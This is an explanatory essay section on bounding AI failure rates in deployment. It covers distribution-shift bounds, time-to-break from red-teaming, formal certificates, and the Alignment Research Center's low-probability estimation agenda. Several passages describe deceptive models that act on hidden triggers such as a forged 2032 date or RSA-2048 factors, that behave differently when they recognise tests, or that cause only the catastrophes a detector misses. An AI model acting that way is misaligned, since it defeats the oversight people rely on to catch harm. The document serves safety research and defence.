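Developers should allow for a method's error before comparing its estimate with a target. If estimates are typically within a factor of 16 of the true rate, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, meeting a target of 10⁻⁹ requires an estimate below about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. This margin covers only the kinds of failure that the method could reach.

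## What can be guaranteed about failures in deployment

The test of Redwood's injury filter put an upper limit of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ on its failure rate. That limit applies to one fixed classifier on one collection of fan fiction prompts. Extending it to deployment requires several assumptions, and a developer can check only some of them.

### What a measured bound assumes

A bound such as the rule of three assumes that:

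- test inputs come from the same distribution as deployment inputs
- the trials are independent
- the judge is reliable
- the model stays the same
- nobody used the test set to tune the model

Repeated prompts and labelling errors can each make the bound much too low (see the section on random sampling). Independence matters less in deployment, because n uses produce np failures on average even if the failures are related. But they may all occur in one afternoon if a dangerous prompt spreads online.

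It is easy to tune on the test set by accident. Suppose a developer trains 25 classifiers, tests them all on the same n inputs, and releases one that had no failures. A classifier with a true failure rate of 3/n has a 5% chance of showing no failures. If all 25 have that failure rate and their results are independent, the chance that at least one shows no failures is 72%. To keep the total risk of a mistake at 5%, the developer can allow only a 0.2% risk for each classifier, which raises the bound on the failure rate from 3/n to ln(500)/n, or about 6.2/n. This correction works only if all 25 classifiers existed before the test, so a developer who reads the failures and retrains on them needs a new test set.

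Retraining also breaks the assumption that the model stays the same, and a new system prompt or tool can break it too. Even with frozen weights, a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them.

### How far a change in inputs can raise the rate

Let T(x) be the probability of input x in testing, D(x) its probability in deployment, and f(x) the probability that the system fails on it. Suppose that no input is more than K times likelier in deployment than in testing, so that D(x) ≤ K · T(x) for every x. Then

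Σ D(x) · f(x) ≤ K × Σ T(x) · f(x).

If no input becomes more than K times as common in deployment, the failure rate can rise at most K-fold. With K = 100, the upper limit on the filter's failure rate rises from 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.56%, or about one released story in 180. The rate rises by the full factor only if every failing input becomes 100 times as common.

A long text can exceed even a K of 100, because small differences in the probability of each word multiply. If each of 50 words is up to 10% more likely in deployment, given the words before it, the whole passage can be 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely.

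Sampling can't confirm K either, because an input type that makes up a billionth of the test distribution will probably be missing from the test. A looser version of the bound allows a share δ of deployment traffic to break the limit. The system might fail on all of those inputs, so the bound becomes Kp + δ, where p is the failure rate in testing. For a target of 10⁻⁹, δ must also be below 10⁻⁹.

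The bound also gives a reason to push failure rates far below the level that would matter on the test distribution. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the Alignment Research Center's work, says the main reason to study such tiny probabilities is that they can rise a great deal when the inputs change. A rate of 10⁻¹² can rise a thousandfold and still be only 10⁻⁹.

### Attackers who search for failures

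An attacker who finds one input x* that always fails can submit it every time. Its probability in deployment is then 1, so K must be at least 1/T(x*). But x* is also one of the failures that make up p, so p is at least T(x*), and therefore

K · p ≥ 1.

The bound allows a failure rate of 100%, however small p is. If the test distribution could never produce x*, no finite K exists. Only a system with no failing inputs would be safe from an attacker with unlimited time.

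Real attackers have limited time, which is why Redwood measured minutes per successful attack. This measure lets developers compare two versions of a system, or judge whether an attack would take more time than it is worth to the attacker. Anthropic's final filter system went through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a complete break. If attackers succeed at a constant rate, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/1,700 breaks per hour, or about one every 570 hours. At that rate, a thousand equally skilled attackers could still find nearly two breaks an hour.

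Time-to-break can't replace a failure rate because it depends on the attackers' skill and tools, and once someone publishes a successful attack, everyone else can copy it. It also gives little information about accidents, since the time needed to break Redwood's filter doubled without any measurable change in its failures on ordinary stories.

### Formal certificates

A *formal certificate* is a proof about every input in a stated set. It doesn't depend on how likely each input is, so it holds against any attacker who chooses inputs from the set. The set usually contains all slightly changed versions of one input, such as every image in which each pixel differs by at most 1% from the same pixel in a given photograph.

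*Bound propagation* works through a network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could take. For example, a network might take an input x between 0.4 and 0.6 and add two hidden units, max(x − 0.5, 0) and max(0.5 − x, 0), to get a harm score. Each unit lies between 0 and 0.1, so the score cannot exceed 0.2, which proves that no input in the range reaches a threshold of 0.25.

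The true maximum is only 0.1, because the two units are never positive together. With a threshold of 0.15, the method would fail to certify this network even though its output stays below the threshold. The gap between the computed bound and the true maximum grows from layer to layer. Splitting the range at 0.5 and bounding each half separately gives the exact maximum here, but in a large network the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Bound propagation has therefore worked best on fairly small image classifiers, often ones trained specially to keep the bounds tight.

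*Randomised smoothing* scales to larger networks because it ignores their internals. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability at least p, no change to the input shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares.

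If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the developer can certify a radius of 3.8σ with 99.9% confidence. Reducing the chance of a wrong certificate to one in a billion only lowers the radius to 3.5σ with the same copies. The main limit is that the guarantee covers only small changes to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified correct answers for 49% of test photographs from the ImageNet collection in 2019, for changes of length up to 0.5, and Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 0.5 alters each colour value by about a third of one brightness step out of 255.

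Text filters can have certificates too. Erase-and-check, a 2023 method by Kumar and colleagues, runs a filter on a prompt and on every version with up to d tokens removed from the end, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them as harmful. If the filter recognises a harmful request, an attacker cannot hide it by adding d or fewer tokens after it, because one of the versions checked is the original request. The guarantee does not cover a request that the filter misses on its own, or one that the attacker rewords.

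As of 2025, most certificates for trained networks were still local. They prove that a network's answer stays the same near a known input, but they don't show whether that answer is right or how the network behaves on inputs farther away.

### Why nobody can certify the absence of injuries

To certify the injury filter, someone would first have to define the set of injurious stories mathematically. Redwood's labellers had eight pages of clarifications and still disagreed. The set can't be defined as small changes to known examples, because changing one word can reverse the correct label, as when "the knife missed him" becomes "the knife hit him". A second classifier could be used in place of a definition, but a proof that the two classifiers always agree would not rule out a story that both misclassify.

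Some other domains have formal definitions. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) lists board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. In a driving simulator, a collision is a geometric condition that a program can check. But a proof about the simulator would not account for differences between the simulator and real streets.

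### Estimating risk from the weights

The Alignment Research Center is trying to develop something weaker than a proof: a best estimate of the failure rate, worked out from the model's internal structure, that does not require anyone to find a failing input. With M as the model, D as a distribution of inputs and C as the catastrophe detector, it proposes to train on

min over M of max over D of P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

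If D always produces the same input, this is ordinary adversarial training on one attack, so the new objective includes the old one as a special case. The new objective is easier for the attacker, who only has to describe a distribution that contains some failing inputs.

Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A red team can forge newspapers from 2032, but the model may notice an implausible detail, such as the wrong president. The red team could also fill in those details at random. Suppose three details have to be right, and each is right once in 100 tries. About one document in a million would then trigger the failure, so the red team would probably not see one in 10,000 attempts. An estimator that found the model's checks for the three details could multiply their probabilities and report 10⁻⁶, and training could then reduce that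 estimate.

The Alignment Research Center argues that such estimates could expose a deceptive model even if they are not very accurate. A model that waits for a safe moment to do harm will occasionally mistake a test for deployment, so its failure rate should be far higher than that of a harmless model, which would almost never cause a complex catastrophe by accident. A deceptive model can also pass tests without recognising them. If it misbehaves at random once in ten million uses, it has about a 90% chance of passing a million tests, and would then fail about 100 times in a billion uses.

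Multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer when the events are dependent. In one of the Center's examples, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input twice and checks whether the two answers match. They always match, but an estimator that models one layer at a time and can't capture the function treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

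### The matching sampling principle and the results so far

The Center's first experiments on small language models ended with its method behind importance sampling. It then set itself a more basic goal, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the *matching sampling principle*. This is a conjecture that for any network design there is an algorithm that:

- takes the network's weights and a short explanation of their structure
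- estimates the average output in about the time that N runs of the network would take
- has a squared error no larger than sampling would have, which is the variance of the output divided by N
- is *mechanistic*, meaning that it never assumes that unseen inputs behave like the ones it has seen

The last condition has no formal definition, but an example makes it clearer. Suppose a structural argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ because there is no known reason for the other inputs to give 1 as well. This caution is useful when a model behaves well on every input tested but might fail on others.

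The conjecture requires accuracy on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer. The Center hopes to build the explanation during training by recording structure as it forms. If that cost as much as the training itself, the Center would consider it a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

Wu and colleagues achieved the goal for wide networks with random weights. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the distribution's mean, variances, covariances and higher-order departures from a bell curve. For a fixed depth and high enough precision, it needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width.

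The method did especially well on rare events. The comparison with sampling used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and gave both approaches about the same computation, enough for 5,695 samples. The method's error was under 30% for probabilities of around 2 × 10⁻⁶, which sampling could not distinguish from zero with that many samples. The method outperformed every baseline down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

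However, these networks were untrained. The most detailed version of the method also began to perform worse than sampling at eight hidden layers. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for improvements, because the methods break down as depth grows. Wu and colleagues successfully used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

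Trained networks remain much harder. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest trained model the Center more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The researchers put substantial effort into the next model, which has 432 parameters, but failed to understand it fully.

In December 2026 the programme had a setback. The squared error of sampling shrinks like 1/N, so its sum over N grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The Center had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite. AI systems could then have searched for good estimators by checking a purely formal property. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture, which makes the main conjecture very likely false. The counterexample does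 not refute the matching sampling principle, which is weaker. Hilton and colleagues consider the result only a small negative update on the overall agenda, but they call the person-year they spent on the conjecture a strategic mistake.

### Is the problem tractable?

*Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former employee of the Center, doubts that useful estimates are possible. Its author imagines prompting ChatGPT with ten random dictionary words and trying to estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending in a death threat. So many unlikely stories could lead to that response that the author sees no way to add up their probabilities.

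The Center agrees that accurate estimates are out of reach in general, since the problem is at least NP-hard, but argues that an estimate only has to use the information that went into making the model. Suppose a model misbehaves when its input meets 100 logical conditions, each of which excludes one input in eight. Finding an input that meets them all may be infeasible, but if someone picked the conditions at random, (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, is a sensible estimate of the fraction of inputs that do. If training selected conditions that the same inputs tend to meet, the estimate would be far too low, but an observer of the training process could in principle notice the selection. The essay's author spent a year at the Center and still could not explain what it means to have as much information as the training process uses.

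A deceptive model could also misbehave only after receiving a signal that nobody can produce yet, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen to be very hard to factor. Any distribution a red team writes down gives the right factors an astronomically small chance, so training on the estimate would hardly affect the model. Hilton suggests defining the distribution implicitly, for example as all inputs with a particular hash, even if the red team can't generate any of them. This would need an estimator that works from a description alone, and the Center has not shown that one exists.

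Another objection is that a model's failure rate can depend on how often certain properties occur together in real data, and the model's weights may contain no information about this. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in 8 × 10⁻¹² of prompts. If they always occur together, the figure is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher.

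The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, accepts that some facts about the world must be learned from samples. It argues that this is safe because nothing has shaped the data to fool the model's developers, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. It adds that the Center has spent very little time on this problem. It also notes that the former employee's criticism of the agenda predates most of the current work. One complaint was that the Center's methods had never beaten a good baseline on rare events. In the 2026 results they did, but only for random networks.

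*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* makes a similar criticism of the search for explanations. It argues that an explanation has to divide limited capacity among all the behaviours worth explaining, and that nobody knows how to do this. According to a later reply to the post, the newer plan, which uses a family of estimators for different computing budgets, no longer seems to need such a division.

### A detector that the model cannot fool

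Even a perfect estimator would only estimate how often the detector C raises an alarm. The Center's default plan is to build C from a weaker, trusted AI system that has more time than the model and can question it and run experiments. If C catches even a small share of catastrophes, the estimate can separate deceptive models from harmless ones. But if some catastrophes always escape C, and the model can tell which, a deceptive model could cause only those and keep its estimated alarm rate at zero. The estimate also can't tell the two kinds of model apart if harmless models set off false alarms more often than deceptive ones misbehave.

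Training makes both errors worse because it rewards any change that lowers the estimate, including those that exploit flaws in the detector or the estimator. The former employee's essay describes this as a separate danger.

The Center plans to address this with *mechanistic anomaly detection*. A second detector, A, would flag any output that looks safe to C for an unusual reason, such as tampering with the evidence. Training would then minimise the probability that either C or A raises an alarm. According to the June 2026 account, nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the Center has mostly set it aside while it works on the estimators.
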